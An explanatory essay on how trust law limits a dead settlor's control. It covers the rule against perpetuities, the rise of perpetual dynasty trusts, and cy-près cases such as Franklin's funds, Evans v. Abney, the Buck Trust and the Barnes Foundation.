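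Macfarlanes' *Exercising powers for improper purposes* explains that the power's wording was broad enough to allow this, but the Privy Council ruled the change invalid because the trustee had used the power for an improper purpose. DQ's *Case Law Update* reports that one brother had expressed his wishes in May 2004, but that didn't make the transfer valid. A trustee must therefore consider a power's purpose as well as its wording.

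Some settlors appoint a protector, a person with specified powers over how the trustee runs the trust, which might include replacing the trustee or vetoing a large payment. Until recently, courts disagreed about whether a protector could veto a lawful decision simply because it seemed unwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Guardian or governor* reports that a Bermuda judge had held that protectors could check only whether a decision was lawful, partly because a wider role might leave trustee and protector deadlocked.

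In March 2026 the Privy Council took the opposite view. It held that protectors whose consent is necessary can judge a decision on its merits unless the instrument provides otherwise, according to Mondaq's *Protector powers re-examined*. The instruments in that case supported this reading. For example, Wedlake Bell's *Globally Speaking* notes that they required the protectors' consent for only certain decisions. The ruling binds courts in Bermuda and will probably influence courts elsewhere. Some existing trusts may therefore give protectors more power than their trustees had assumed, even though the instruments have not changed.

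### Whether the living should obey

Hirsch and Wang (1992), in *A Qualitative Theory of the Dead Hand*, describe two extreme views: that the dead no longer exist and deserve no deference, and that a right to use property in life includes a right to control it forever. The law generally falls in between, partly by limiting how long the dead can control property.

The oldest argument for honouring a settlor's wishes is that people have a natural right to dispose of wealth they created by their own work. The 17th-century philosophers John Locke and Hugo Grotius held versions of this view. William Paley, a later English philosopher, replied that much of what people own, especially land, isn't the product of their labour. Even if the right exists, extending it from choosing who receives property to controlling what they do with it needs a further argument.

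A more practical reason is to protect the beneficiary. In *Saunders v Vautier is bad law and should be repealed*, Grant gives the example of a parent whose trust provides food and housing for a chronically ill child. The English rule would let that child, once an adult of sound mind, end the trust and spend the money on drugs. This is a real drawback of the rule, but a well-advised parent can avoid it by giving the trustee discretion and making other people possible beneficiaries. The rule is therefore hardest on settlors with simple wills or poor advice.

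Others defend the settlor's freedom for its own sake. Fogel, an American legal scholar whose article Jotwell reviews, argues that courts fail to respect that freedom when they favor the beneficiaries who appear before them over the settlor. The usual reply is that a gift transfers the right to decide. If the money belongs to the daughter, her mother shouldn't still be choosing when she can spend it. The mother also can no longer regret a bad rule and change it, as a living owner could.

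The dispute is sharpest over instructions that reduce the value of the trust, such as an order never to sell a particular company's shares. Owners can make foolish choices with their own property, but the *Uniform Trust Code*'s comments reject "unreasonable restrictions" on property held for others. Cooper objects in *Empty Promises* that courts have traditionally respected such instructions and that an objective test of prudence does not account for what the settlor wanted. For example, a settlor might knowingly accept a lower return to keep a family business together.

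Hirsch and Wang argue that the law should treat different kinds of control differently, instead of judging them only by how long they last. When the mother chooses her daughter over a cousin, she is deciding whom to benefit. If she also forbids the bank to sell certain shares, she is relying on a forecast about a company, and she won't be there to correct it.

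## The rule against perpetuities, how it works and why it has retreated

Hirsch and Wang want the law to consider what kind of control a dead owner has, but the law's best-known limit on that control is based on time. The rule against perpetuities voids a future interest in property if the interest might vest too long after its creation. English judges developed the rule over about 150 years, in response to landowners who tried to keep estates in their families forever. In the United States it has lost much of its force since 1986, largely because of a tax exemption.

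### Entails and the lawsuits that broke them

A statute of 1285 let an English landowner grant land to someone "and the heirs of his body", an arrangement called an entail. The land passed to the eldest heir in each generation until the family line died out, and no holder could sell more than the right to use it during their own life. By the fifteenth century, families held much of England's land this way. In *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, Cronan (2023) writes that holders couldn't easily mortgage or exchange the land and had little reason to improve it beyond what they needed for an income. A lender who accepted entailed land as security could lose that security when the borrower died.

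Judges left the statute alone but allowed a staged lawsuit, the common recovery, that got around it:

1. A cooperative plaintiff sued the holder and claimed to be the land's true owner.
2. The holder called on a third person, who owned no land, to defend the title.
3. The holder lost on purpose, and the plaintiff received the land free of the entail.
4. The plaintiff transferred it back to the holder, who could now sell it.
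5. The holder's descendants became entitled to land of equal value from the third person, who had none to give.

Courts accepted this procedure by 1472. It worked only if an adult currently held the entail, so landowners' lawyers later devised the strict settlement to prevent that. When the heir to an estate married, he gave up the entail he was due to inherit in exchange for the right to use the land for life, and the entail went to his unborn children. When his son grew up, the family would press him to make the same bargain, but he could refuse, wait for his father to die and then bring the staged lawsuit. Strict settlements therefore kept land in a family for generations only because each heir agreed to renew them.

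Lawyers also wrote gifts that would shift from one person to another if some event happened, perhaps generations later. In the Duke of Norfolk's Case (1682), the Earl of Arundel had given property to his second son, Henry, on terms that would pass it to a younger son, Charles, if Henry inherited the main family estate from his eldest brother. Henry inherited the estate but refused to give up the other property, and Charles sued. Lord Nottingham upheld the arrangement because the shift could happen only within the lifetimes of people already alive. *Congress Promotes Perpetual Trusts* (Waggoner, 2014) reports that Nottingham didn't fix a limit for other cases, but suggested that one would apply "when any inconvenience appears."

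Later judges allowed up to 21 extra years for an heir who was still a child, and by 1833 they allowed the full 21 years whether or not a child was involved. *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* (Dukeminier and Krier, 2003) attributes the period to what a father could sensibly judge. He knew which of his living relatives were likely to waste the family's land, but he could know nothing about people not yet born.

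### Three gifts to a grandchild

The Harvard professor John Chipman Gray gave the rule its standard wording in the late nineteenth century. In paraphrase, a future interest is void unless it is certain, when it is created, to vest or fail no later than 21 years after the death of someone alive at that time. Lawyers call that person a measuring life.

Suppose a woman's will leaves $300,000 to "my first grandchild to reach 25". She has one daughter, and no grandchild has reached 25 when she dies. A lawyer would test the gift in four steps:

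1. Find the starting date. A will takes effect when its maker dies.
2. Find the event that makes the gift vest. Here, a grandchild has to turn 25.
3. Look for a measuring life. The daughter is the best candidate, because no more grandchildren can be born after her death (apart from the months the law allows for a child already in the womb).
4. Try to imagine the event happening too late. The daughter could have a baby a year after her mother's death. She and everyone else who was alive when her mother died could then die when the baby is two. The baby would turn 25 twenty-three years later, which is two years too late.

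The gift is void from the start, and the money goes back into the woman's estate. This is true even if the daughter already has a son who will turn 25 next month, because he might die before his birthday.

If the will had specified 21 instead of 25, the gift would be valid. Any grandchild must be born or conceived by the time the daughter dies, and so will either reach 21 or die within the permitted period.

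Now suppose the woman instead puts the money in an irrevocable trust during her lifetime, for her first grandchild to reach 21. The period starts immediately. She could still have another child, who couldn't be a measuring life because that child wasn't alive when she created the trust. Everyone who was alive then could die, and 30 years later that child could have a baby who becomes the first grandchild to reach 21. The trust's gift is therefore void, although the same words in her will would have been valid.

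The rule voids gifts to a group even more easily. If a will leaves money to "A's children who reach 25" and one child's share might vest too late, the whole gift fails, including the shares of children who are already over 25.

### How a trust can outlast the period

The rule limits how late an interest may vest but sets no date by which a trust must end. In an example adapted from *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income* (Sitkoff, 2005), a will creates a trust that pays income to Ann for life, then to her children for their lives, and then gives the capital to Ben. Ann is 30 and childless when the will takes effect.

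Ben's interest vests immediately because it has no condition left to meet, though he or his heirs will have to wait for the money. The children's interests vest no later than Ann's death, because she can have no more children after that. Every interest therefore satisfies the rule. But if Ann has a child at 45 who lives to 95, the trust will last 110 years.

The rule still tends to shorten trusts. Once every interest has vested, all the owners of the property are known, and they can agree to end the trust. Sitkoff adds that after the perpetuities period has passed, even an American settlor can't stop them. Charitable trusts are exempt from the rule and may last for ever.

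### Impossible children and royal babies

The test in step 4 counts any possibility, however far-fetched. In *Jee v. Audley* (1787), Edward Audley left £1,000 to his niece Mary Hall and her descendants. If her line died out, the money would go to whichever daughters of John and Elizabeth Jee were living then. Hall was about 40 and unmarried, and the Jees were very old and had four daughters.

A gift to only those four daughters would have been valid, because they could take it only while they were alive. But the court assumed that the Jees could have a fifth daughter after Audley's death, even though Elizabeth was over 70. Hall's line might then die out more than 21 years after the death of everyone who had been alive when Audley died, with only the fifth daughter left to claim the money, so the gift to the Jee daughters was void.

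W. Barton Leach, a Harvard professor who campaigned against such results in the 1950s, called this kind of case the "fertile octogenarian". In another of his examples, the "unborn widow", a will leaves income to a man for life, then to his widow for life, and then the capital to his descendants who are alive at her death. The man is already married, but his wife might die and he might marry someone who wasn't born when the will took effect. She could outlive him by more than 21 years, so the gift to the descendants is void. Cronan also mentions a court that assumed a gravel pit might never run out of gravel, and another that wasn't certain the Second World War would end in time.

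A good lawyer could avoid these traps with a saving clause, which ends the trust just before it would break the rule. The people who lost their gifts were mostly those whose lawyers had made mistakes, and they couldn't always recover their losses from the lawyer. In 1961 the California Supreme Court held that a lawyer who had drafted a will that may have broken the rule was not liable for malpractice.

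Good lawyers could also stretch the period, because a measuring life needs no connection with the gift. A royal lives clause names all the living descendants of a king or queen, in the expectation that at least one will reach a great age and that the public will know when they die. Disney used one in a 2023 agreement about land around its Florida theme parks. If a court rejected the agreement's perpetual term, it would run until 21 years after the death of the last survivor among King Charles III's descendants alive at the date of the agreement. The rule thus voided modest family gifts that would almost certainly have vested in time, but let a settlor with a skilled lawyer tie up property for more than a century.

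### Thellusson's compound interest

Peter Thellusson, a very rich merchant who died in 1797, used the perpetuities period to make his fortune grow. In a plan the family's lawyer called "posthumous avarice", his will directed trustees to add the income from most of his estate to the capital for as long as any of nine male descendants was alive. None of the nine could spend the money. After the last of them died, the fortune would go to Thellusson's oldest male descendant.

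The family challenged the will, but the House of Lords upheld it in 1805. The money would certainly vest when the last of the nine died, and it didn't matter that the nine wouldn't receive it themselves. The Lords also held that trustees could accumulate income for as long as the rule against perpetuities allowed vesting to be delayed.

By one well-known estimate, the starting value of £600,000 would have grown to between £19 million and £38.4 million. Parliament was alarmed enough to act before the Lords ruled. A statute of 1800 let later settlors have income accumulated only during their own lives, for 21 years after their deaths, or during certain people's childhoods.

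The trust ended in 1856 with less than £1 million, having grown by under 0.9% a year. Sitkoff argues that the fear was always exaggerated, because a trust can grow faster than everyone else's wealth only if its investments do better than everyone else's. Trustees of that period usually bought safe, low-return assets, and Thellusson's trust also had to pay for years of court supervision.

England's Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 removed the limits on accumulation for new private trusts. Most American states with a statute on accumulation allow it for the same period as vesting, so they would uphold Thellusson's will. But a state can abolish the rule against perpetuities without abolishing its limit on accumulation. Sitkoff thinks this could matter for modern perpetual trusts, many of which are designed to retain income.

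### Judging gifts by what happens

Leach's remedy for the fertile octogenarian was for courts to wait and see what happens, rather than void a gift because of what might happen. If the daughter in the earlier example dies when her eldest child is 10, that child can reach 25 within the permitted period, 15 years later, and the gift is valid. Pennsylvania passed the first wait-and-see law in 1947. The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and professors, endorsed the approach in 1979.

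In 1953, Lewis Simes, a Michigan professor, had raised three objections to the change. He argued that it was unclear whose lives a court should wait for, that nobody would know for decades whether a gift was valid, and that the change favoured dead-hand control so much that the rule would no longer exist in anything like its familiar form. Dukeminier and Krier think the first two problems turned out to be minor but that he was right about the third.

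The Uniform Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities, a model law published in 1986, avoided the question of whose lives to use. A gift is valid if it passes the traditional test or if it actually vests within 90 years. If it does neither, a court rewrites it at the end of the 90 years to match the settlor's plan as closely as possible. Waggoner, who led the drafting, describes 90 years as a conservative approximation of the traditional period. More than half the states adopted the law.

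Dukeminier and Krier object that 90 is "a number and not a principle". The old period was awkward, but it reflected an idea about how far ahead a settlor could see. When the period is just a number, legislators can easily ask why it shouldn't be larger. Florida replaced its 90 years with 360. A law professor there repeated a story, possibly untrue, that legislators had simply multiplied by four. Waggoner defends the 90-year period by arguing that most doubtful gifts vest long before it ends, so its length hardly matters. That is convincing for gifts that break the rule by accident, but less so for gifts by settlors who plan to use as many years as the law allows.

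England's 2009 Act also sets a single fixed period, 125 years, for most trusts created since April 2010, and combines it with wait-and-see. The English Law Commission had recommended 125 years because it was probably the longest period that a royal lives clause could achieve. The reform made a period of that length available to every settlor, where previously only well-advised settlors could get it.

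### A tax exemption with no end date

None of these reforms was meant to let private trusts last for ever. Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota had allowed perpetual trusts by 1983, but Dukeminier and Krier found little sign that anyone used them. Demand for such trusts grew later, after federal tax law changed.

Suppose a father leaves money in trust to pay income to his daughter for life and then to her children for their lives. Before 1986, the federal estate tax applied to the money when he died but not when she did, because it wasn't hers to pass on. Congress closed this gap in 1986 with a tax on generation-skipping transfers, which applies when wealth in a trust moves down a generation. The rate has been 40% since 2013. But Congress also gave each person a $1 million exemption, which had risen to $12.92 million by 2023.

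Once a trust is exempt, it stays exempt however much it grows and however long it lasts. Without the exemption, wealth that loses 40% to the tax at each of four successive generations ends up at about 13% of what it would have been untaxed. Congress set no time limit on the exemption because state perpetuities law already limited how long a trust could last.

States then had a reason to remove that limit, because a settlor can create a trust in a state without living there, and the trust brings fees to local banks and lawyers. Delaware stated in the preamble to its 1995 law that it wanted to stay competitive with South Dakota and Wisconsin. New Jersey repealed its rule so that its banks could offer perpetual trusts too. *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach, 2005) reports that twenty states had abolished the rule for trusts by the end of 2004, and estimates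 that about $100 billion in trust assets had moved to such states by 2003. States that abolished the rule but taxed the income of trusts from elsewhere saw no detectable increase, which suggests that settlors cared more about tax than about controlling their descendants. The $100 billion covers all kinds of trust, though, and nobody knows how much of it was in perpetual ones.

The rule was probably easier to remove because it was so technical. *The Death of the Rule Against Perpetuities* (2000) says one cause of its decline was that the subject was too technical to hold anyone's interest. But banks and estate lawyers had a direct stake in the outcome.

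Crawford (2012), in *Who Is Afraid Of Perpetual Trusts?*, counted 21 states that allowed perpetual trusts. Two years later, Waggoner listed 19 states and the District of Columbia with no limit, and eight more states with limits of 360 to 1,000 years. Texas and Minnesota have since joined the second group. If no state on Waggoner's list has returned to a shorter limit, 29 states now allow private trusts to last for centuries or forever. The encyclopedia article *Dynasty trust* gives a lower figure, about half of the states, but any count depends on how long a "near-perpetual" trust must be allowed to last.

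The table gives some current limits. The American figures come from the estate-planning company Trust & Will, except for Minnesota's, which is from Mercer Advisors' *What changed with Minnesota's dynasty trust law in 2025?*

| Place | Limit for a new private trust |
|---|---|
| Alaska, New Hampshire, New Jersey, South Dakota | None |
| Delaware | None, except 110 years for land |
| Florida, Wyoming | 1,000 years |
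| Minnesota | 500 years (90 until May 2025) |
| Nevada | 365 years |
| Tennessee | 360 years |
| Texas | 300 years |
| States that keep the uniform act's period | Typically about 90 years |
| England and Wales | 125 years |

Some of these laws may be open to challenge. Horowitz and Sitkoff (2014), in *Unconstitutional Perpetual Trusts*, point out that nine state constitutions forbid "perpetuities", and that five of those states have statutes allowing perpetual trusts. Nevada's voters declined to remove their state's ban in 2002.

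### A trust with 114,500 beneficiaries

A typical perpetual trust lets the trustee distribute money among all the settlor's living descendants, each of whom could sue the trustee. Waggoner projected how many there would be, assuming that each descendant has two children, generations are 25 years apart and three generations are alive at once. A trust would have about 450 beneficiaries after 150 years, more than 7,000 after 250 and about 114,500 after 350. By then, the youngest would be no more closely related to the settlor than a stranger is. If Samuel Hinckley, who died in Massachusetts in 1662, had created such a trust, its beneficiaries would include the families of both Barack Obama and George H. W. Bush.

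The projection depends heavily on family size. With 1.6 children per descendant, close to recent American birth rates, it gives about 3,700 beneficiaries after 350 years. Waggoner acknowledges that marriages between distant cousins would also reduce the total, while longer lives would increase it. Many trusts let a descendant direct a share of the capital to their own children outright, but that money loses its tax exemption, so descendants have a reason to leave it in the trust. Even a few thousand beneficiaries would be mostly strangers to one another, with competing claims on one fund.

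Waggoner's other concern is that the document will go out of date. A trust written in 1650 could not have provided for children conceived after a parent's death, or for adopted children, since England had no legal adoption until 1926. Today's definitions of "descendants" will presumably seem just as incomplete in 300 years. The original trustee is also unlikely to last that long, because banks merge and close.

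In 2010 the American Law Institute unanimously adopted a statement that the movement towards perpetual trusts is "ill advised", a position that Waggoner's *Curtailing Dead-Hand Control* (2010) sets out. The Institute also proposed limiting how long a trust lasts, instead of how late its interests vest. A family trust could continue until the death of the settlor's last surviving child or grandchild, including grandchildren born after the settlor died. If its terms required it to last longer, a court would change them, usually by distributing the property to the descendants then living. This rule is easier to apply than Gray's test and closer to the old rule's purpose, but a state that wants to attract trust business has no reason to adopt it.

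### In defence of perpetual trusts

Few academics defend perpetual trusts, but those who do make some reasonable points. Crawford accepts that the trusts raise serious policy questions but rejects Waggoner's description of them as "folly". Crawford thinks lawyers have too little experience with them to know, so the law should wait and see. Waggoner replies in a footnote that Crawford had earlier promoted Alaska's perpetual trusts while in private practice. This is useful background, but it doesn't answer Crawford's argument.

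Crawford is right that there is little experience with perpetual trusts. Trusts created to use the 1986 exemption are at most about 40 years old, and the old rule would have allowed many of them to last about a century anyway. The crowds of beneficiaries and the lawsuits are still predictions. But waiting to see would make any problems harder to fix. Settlors keep creating perpetual trusts, so by the time anyone can judge the results, there will be far more of them to unwind, and their settlors won't be alive to agree to changes.

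A second defence is that the rule's original purpose has largely gone. An entail took a particular piece of land off the market, but a modern trustee can normally sell any asset and buy another, so the property keeps circulating even if the trust never ends. Dukeminier and Krier suggest that the rule may have been outdated well before 1986, and that the tax merely gave enough people a reason to seek its repeal. The power to sell answers the complaint about unsaleable land but not the one about foresight, since the trustee is still bound by a dead person's decisions about who benefits and when.

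In *A Defense of Perpetual Trusts*, Fein (2022) argues that critics have looked only at rich families avoiding tax. Legislatures had to make special exceptions before private foundations and stewardship trusts could last forever. Now that anyone can create a perpetual trust, Fein expects new kinds that benefit society. That may happen, but a state could allow for it without letting every family create a perpetual trust. There is also a local economic case. In *A Lawyer with a Candlestick in the Conservatory*, Crawford (2014) notes that trust business creates jobs even in states that collect no tax from the trusts. But if the trusts would otherwise have been set up in another state, that state loses the jobs.

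Perpetual trusts may also give settlors less control than the name suggests. Many states now let a trustee who has discretion over payments "decant" a trust, that is, move its property into a new trust with different terms, usually without asking a court. The power has limits, including a duty to act in the beneficiaries' interests. Still, a fund could keep its tax exemption for centuries while successive trustees replace much of what the settlor wrote.

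## When a settlor's plan fails, and what courts do about it

A charitable trust has no fixed time limit, so it can continue after its terms stop making sense. The trust may achieve its purpose, or the purpose may prove impossible. Its methods may stop working, the law may change, or the fund may grow far beyond what the purpose seems to need. Courts can change a trust's purpose or only the details of how trustees carry it out, but they are much less willing to change the purpose.

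### Changing the purpose and changing the details

The power to change a charitable purpose is called cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Under the traditional rules, which Magallanes, in *Beyond Donor Intent*, sets out, a court can use it if three conditions hold:

1. The trust has a charitable purpose.
2. That purpose has become illegal, impossible or impracticable.
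3. The settlor had a general charitable intent, meaning a preference for helping a similar cause over letting the trust end.

If the third condition fails, the trust ends and the property goes back to the settlor or their estate. If all three hold, the court chooses a new purpose close to the old one. In 1867, for example, after the country had abolished slavery, a Massachusetts court redirected a bequest for the antislavery campaign to the education of freed people.

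The new purpose can be very close to the original one. In 1899 Panthea Hopkins left her house to her church as a home for its pastor. The church later wanted to sell the house, pay the pastor a housing allowance and put the proceeds in its general account. The court allowed the sale, but made the church keep the money in a separate fund for the pastor's housing.

Under a second doctrine, deviation, courts keep the trust's purpose and change the terms that obstruct it. The Uniform Trust Code covers deviation in section 412 and cy-près in section 413.

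| Section | What a court can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 412(a) | Change any term, or end the trust | The settlor didn't anticipate the circumstances, and the change would further the trust's purposes |
| 412(b) | Change administrative terms only | Keeping them would be impracticable or wasteful, or would impair the trust's administration |
| 413 | Redirect a charitable trust's property | The purpose has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful |

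According to the Code's official comments, which the Kansas Judicial Council reprints, section 412(a) is meant to change "inopportune details" to serve the settlor's broader purposes. For instance, a court might increase payments to a beneficiary who has become too ill to work. The section doesn't require a trustee who knows of such a problem to go to court, so a bad term can stay in force because nobody asks for a change.

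Section 413 makes cy-près easier to use by adding "wasteful" to the list of grounds and presuming that the settlor had a general charitable intent. Lopez, in *A Revaluation of Cy Pres Redux*, calls it the most important revision of the power since the nineteenth century. Under the section, a clause that sends a failed charity's property to private individuals works only if the property returns to a living settlor, or if the trust is less than 21 years old when the clause takes effect. A Kansas drafting committee preferred its state's existing statute to Section 413. The Kansas statute applies only if the settlor showed a general intention to give to charity.

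### Franklin's loans to young craftsmen

In a codicil (an addition to a will) of June 1789, Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia under a 200-year plan. The cities were to lend the money at interest to married craftsmen under 25. According to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, Franklin expected Boston's fund to hold £131,000 after 100 years. The managers would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century, by which time it would have grown to £4,061,000 for the city and the state to share. Both totals assume growth of 5% a year without losses.

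The loans stopped working before the first century was over. According to Carosa's *Ben Franklin Trusts* (2017), good borrowers found better rates elsewhere as the economy developed. The fund was presumably left with people whom other lenders had turned down. Towards the end of the century, almost nine in ten Boston borrowers failed to repay and left the debt to their co-signers. Boston stopped lending in 1886.

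The management terms caused trouble too. Franklin had put Boston's fund under the town's "Select Men" and the ministers of its oldest church in each of three denominations. When Boston became a city, it no longer had selectmen, and its aldermen assumed they had inherited the role. In 1894 they and the ministers paid $329,300 to the city treasurer for a technical school. The money stayed there for years while people argued over who controlled it. In 1903 the state's highest court ruled that the ministers were still managers but the aldermen never had been, and the next year it appointed replacements for the selectmen. The school opened in 1908. Franklin's heirs had sued unsuccessfully for the money in 1891.

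Boston's fund reached about $4.5 million by 1990 and Philadelphia's about $2 million, according to Mental Floss' *200-Year-Old Gift From Benjamin Franklin to Boston and Philadelphia*. Woltman (1990), in *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities*, reports $520,000 for Philadelphia, which matches the share that Franklin's formula gave the city alone. Carosa (2017), in *The Tale of Two Trusts*, calculates that Boston missed Franklin's target by nearly 33% and Philadelphia by almost 70%. Those percentages are consistent with converting the target at the 1990 exchange rate, when a pound bought far fewer dollars than in Franklin's time. At the rate when he died, about $4.50 to the pound, his target was roughly $18 million per city, and Boston reached a quarter of it.

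The plan still did much of what Franklin wanted. The Boston school trained people for skilled work, and between 1960 and 1990 the city's fund lent money to more than 7,000 medical students. In Philadelphia, the money helped create a science museum. Franklin had let the managers choose whatever public works they judged most useful to the inhabitants, which left room for institutions he couldn't have imagined. He also set no conditions on the money after 200 years, "not presuming to carry my views farther."

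### A school and a park for white people only

Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia merchant who died in 1831, left $2 million for a boarding school for poor white boys without fathers. The city acted as trustee through a public board, and Girard College opened in 1848. In 1957 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the board, as a state agency, could not turn boys away because of their race. A Pennsylvania court then replaced the board with private trustees, who continued to admit only white boys. A federal appeals court ruled this substitution unconstitutional too in 1968. The school admitted its first Black pupils that year, and Girard's fund continued to pay for poor children's education without the racial restriction.

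A similar dispute in Georgia ended with the loss of the whole gift. In 1911 Senator Augustus Bacon made a will leaving land to the city of Macon for a whites-only park. The city took over the land in 1920, after buying out the people entitled to use it first for about $46,000, and federal workers turned it from a wilderness into a modern park in the 1930s. The city later let Black residents in because it believed it couldn't lawfully run a segregated park. Some of the park's managers sued to restore the restriction. The city resigned as trustee, and a Georgia court appointed private trustees, as the Pennsylvania court had done.

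In 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the park was still a public institution and could not exclude anyone by race. That made Bacon's plan unlawful. Georgia's courts refused to use cy-près to remove the racial restriction and keep the park, and gave the land to Bacon's heirs. The Supreme Court upheld their decision in *Evans v. Abney* (1970).

The Georgia courts looked for Bacon's purpose in his will, which was unusually explicit. It gave white residents the "sole, perpetual and unending" use of the park and forbade any other use "for any reason". Bacon explained that he had kind feelings towards Black people but thought the races should be "forever separate" in their social relations and should not share places of recreation. The courts concluded that he would rather have had no park than an integrated one. His explanation made cy-près harder to apply because it tied the whole gift to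 the one term that the law would no longer permit.

Justice Douglas dissented, drawing a different conclusion from the same will. Bacon had also ordered that the land never be sold or put to another use, and he hadn't left it to his heirs if the trust failed. Douglas reasoned that a park open to everyone would still serve the white residents Bacon wanted to benefit, so it would carry out more of his plan than closing the park. He also pointed out that the heirs couldn't keep the land segregated, since any restaurant or theatre they built would have to serve Black customers. The site is now a strip mall, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *On this day Jan 26, 1970*.

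Justice Brennan objected that Georgia had no right to close a public park to avoid integrating it. Citing both Girard College rulings, he argued that a racial restriction on a public body has no legal effect, so violating the restriction can't be a reason to take the property away. The majority answered that the restriction was Bacon's and that Georgia's courts had only interpreted his will. It regretted the loss of the park but called such losses "part of the price we pay" for letting the dead control property.

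Section 413 would probably have led to a different result, because it provides that a charitable trust doesn't fail when its purpose becomes unlawful. But according to Magallanes, clear language can rebut the presumption of general intent, and Bacon's language was extremely clear.

### The Buck Trust and its unexpected fortune

Beryl Buck, a widow from Marin County, just north of San Francisco, died in 1975. She left $7.6 million, mostly in the shares of a small oil company, to care for the county's needy and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes "in that county". Dale (1987), in *The Buck Trust*, reports that the shares had been trading for between $85 and $126. In 1979 Shell bought them for $3,665 each, and the trust received $253 million.

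Marin was then the second-richest county in the United States, with 227,000 residents. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the trust's income, also served four other counties, and critics called it perverse to spend so much in the one that needed it least. In January 1984 the foundation asked a court to let it spend part of the income in the other four, arguing that the Marin limit had become "impracticable" and "inefficient". The trial began in February 1986, and in late July the foundation withdrew its petition and resigned as trustee. Some supporters of the change were not part of the settlement, so the judge still had to rule, and on August 15 he refused to apply cy-près.

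Buck's general charitable intent was not in doubt. For tax reasons, her lawyers had included a clause that sent the money to other charities if her stated purposes became impossible. The petition failed because those purposes were still practicable. The foundation argued only that the money would do more good elsewhere, not that it had met every need in Marin. Its director had written in 1983 that worthwhile applications from Marin exceeded the trust's income and would do so for at least five more years. A consultant it hired had concluded that no amount of giving was likely to eliminate a community's needs. Early in the trial, the judge excluded evidence about needs in the other counties because those needs had no bearing on whether trustees could carry out the will in Marin.

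To show that its grants in Marin were inefficient, the foundation had its staff criticise charities it had funded and praised for years. This turned the charities against the foundation and embarrassed the staff. The criticism also didn't help the legal argument much, because a poorly chosen grant can be a reason to choose a better one in the same county.

The two sides also disputed what Buck would have wanted if she had known how rich the trust would become. John Simon, a Yale professor, argued that foundations usually match the size of the area they serve to the size of their funds, and that Buck would probably have shared the unexpected wealth with neighbouring counties. The evidence favoured the other side. All five wills she signed between 1961 and 1973 limited the money to Marin. According to John Cook, her lawyer and neighbour, she and her husband had thought the shares were worth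 far more than their market price and told him not to sell. The judge found that she had intended to limit the trust to Marin "irrespective of its value".

The ruling followed the law as most lawyers understood it, but it is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because a single trial judge issued it and nobody appealed. The foundation's lawyers did not appeal even though they had always thought their chances were better in a higher court. The trust paid all the legal fees, which came to more than $12 million.

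Magallanes objects that a wider area would have done the public more good. That is very likely true, but courts applying the traditional test don't consider which use of the money is best. The newer ground of waste might not have been enough either, because the comments on section 413 would let a court redirect part of a fund that is "more than sufficient" for its purposes, and the foundation had not tried to prove that Marin's was. The limit was also less narrow than it sounds, because it restricted where trustees spent the money, not who benefited. In 1987 the judge considered 21 proposals for large projects in the county that might benefit "all humankind", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck's $438-Million Fund*. The trustee that replaced the San Francisco Foundation says more than $1 billion has been directed to Marin so far.

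### The Barnes Foundation moves five miles

Albert Barnes also tied his gift to a place, but his successors persuaded a court to let them move it. He collected about 180 Renoirs, 69 Cézannes and 59 Matisses, among other works, and hung them in his own arrangement in a gallery in Merion, a suburb of Philadelphia. In 1922 he signed a detailed agreement governing his foundation. He died in 1951, and by the early 2000s the foundation was nearly bankrupt, partly through poor management and partly because his restrictions made it hard to raise money. Three other foundations offered to help raise $150 million if the collection moved to the centre of Philadelphia.

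The Barnes board asked the court to let it expand from five members to 15 and move the collection. According to Quimbee's *The Barnes Foundation, a Corporation*, the court treated both requests as questions of deviation. The board therefore had to show that Barnes's terms were preventing the foundation from carrying out his purpose, not that the purpose itself had failed.

In January 2004, Judge Stanley Ott quoted the foundation's charter, which defined it as an educational institution, and asked for evidence that moving was the least drastic way to save it. In December he allowed the move. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004), he concluded that the foundation needed a more accessible site to avoid going broke. The new building had to reproduce Barnes's arrangement of the pictures. Ott did not grant requests to hold special exhibitions or sell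 art from storage, though ArtsJournal's *What The Barnes Decision Is Missing* reports that lawyers couldn't tell whether he had meant to leave these out. He refused to reopen the case in 2011, and the new gallery opened the next year.

Buck and Barnes had both chosen a place, but their cases differed in ways that help explain the different results. Buck's limit was part of her purpose, because it determined which community her money would serve. Ott treated Barnes's building as a means of teaching people about art, which the foundation could do just as well five miles away. The Barnes was also running out of money, while the Buck Trust had plenty. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donors Held Hostage* notes that Barnes had provided for an institution "in Philadelphia or [its] suburbs" to take over if the gallery could no longer support itself, which suggests he cared more about the collection's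 survival than its location.

This distinction is less firm than it looks. Someone who had studied in the Merion gallery might reasonably think its quiet setting was part of what Barnes wanted to teach. Living donors also helped create the need to move by making relocation a condition of their help. Few people were in a position to object. Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood* reports that the request to move would have been virtually unopposed without three Barnes students, yet the court admitted them only as advisers, not as full parties.

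### Changing the terms without a judge

Some trustees can change terms themselves. The San Francisco Foundation had a "variance power", which American community foundations adopted to avoid dead-hand control. It let the foundation redirect a gift without going to court, but the foundation's rules required a unanimous vote of its distribution committee. On the Buck Trust, the committee voted four to two in favour, with one abstention, and the foundation went to court only because it couldn't use the power.

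In many states, trustees of private trusts can instead decant, which means moving the trust's property into a new trust. The theory is that a trustee who may give property to a beneficiary outright should also be able to put it into a new trust for that person. Suppose a trust must pay its beneficiary an income every year, but the trustee may also pay out capital. If the beneficiary becomes disabled, the income may disqualify them from government benefits. The trustee could then move the capital into a new trust under which every payment is discretionary, leaving the old trust empty.

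The Uniform Trust Decanting Act, a model law, limits decanting. According to a summary published by the Kansas Legislature (2023), trustees may not decant in a way that defeats a settlor's charitable or tax-related purpose. They must notify the state official who protects charities if a charitable interest is involved. They also can't use decanting to change their own pay unless every beneficiary agrees or a court approves. Decanting is therefore most useful for family trusts, and a charity in the Barnes's position would still have to go to court.

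### Whether specific terms fail first

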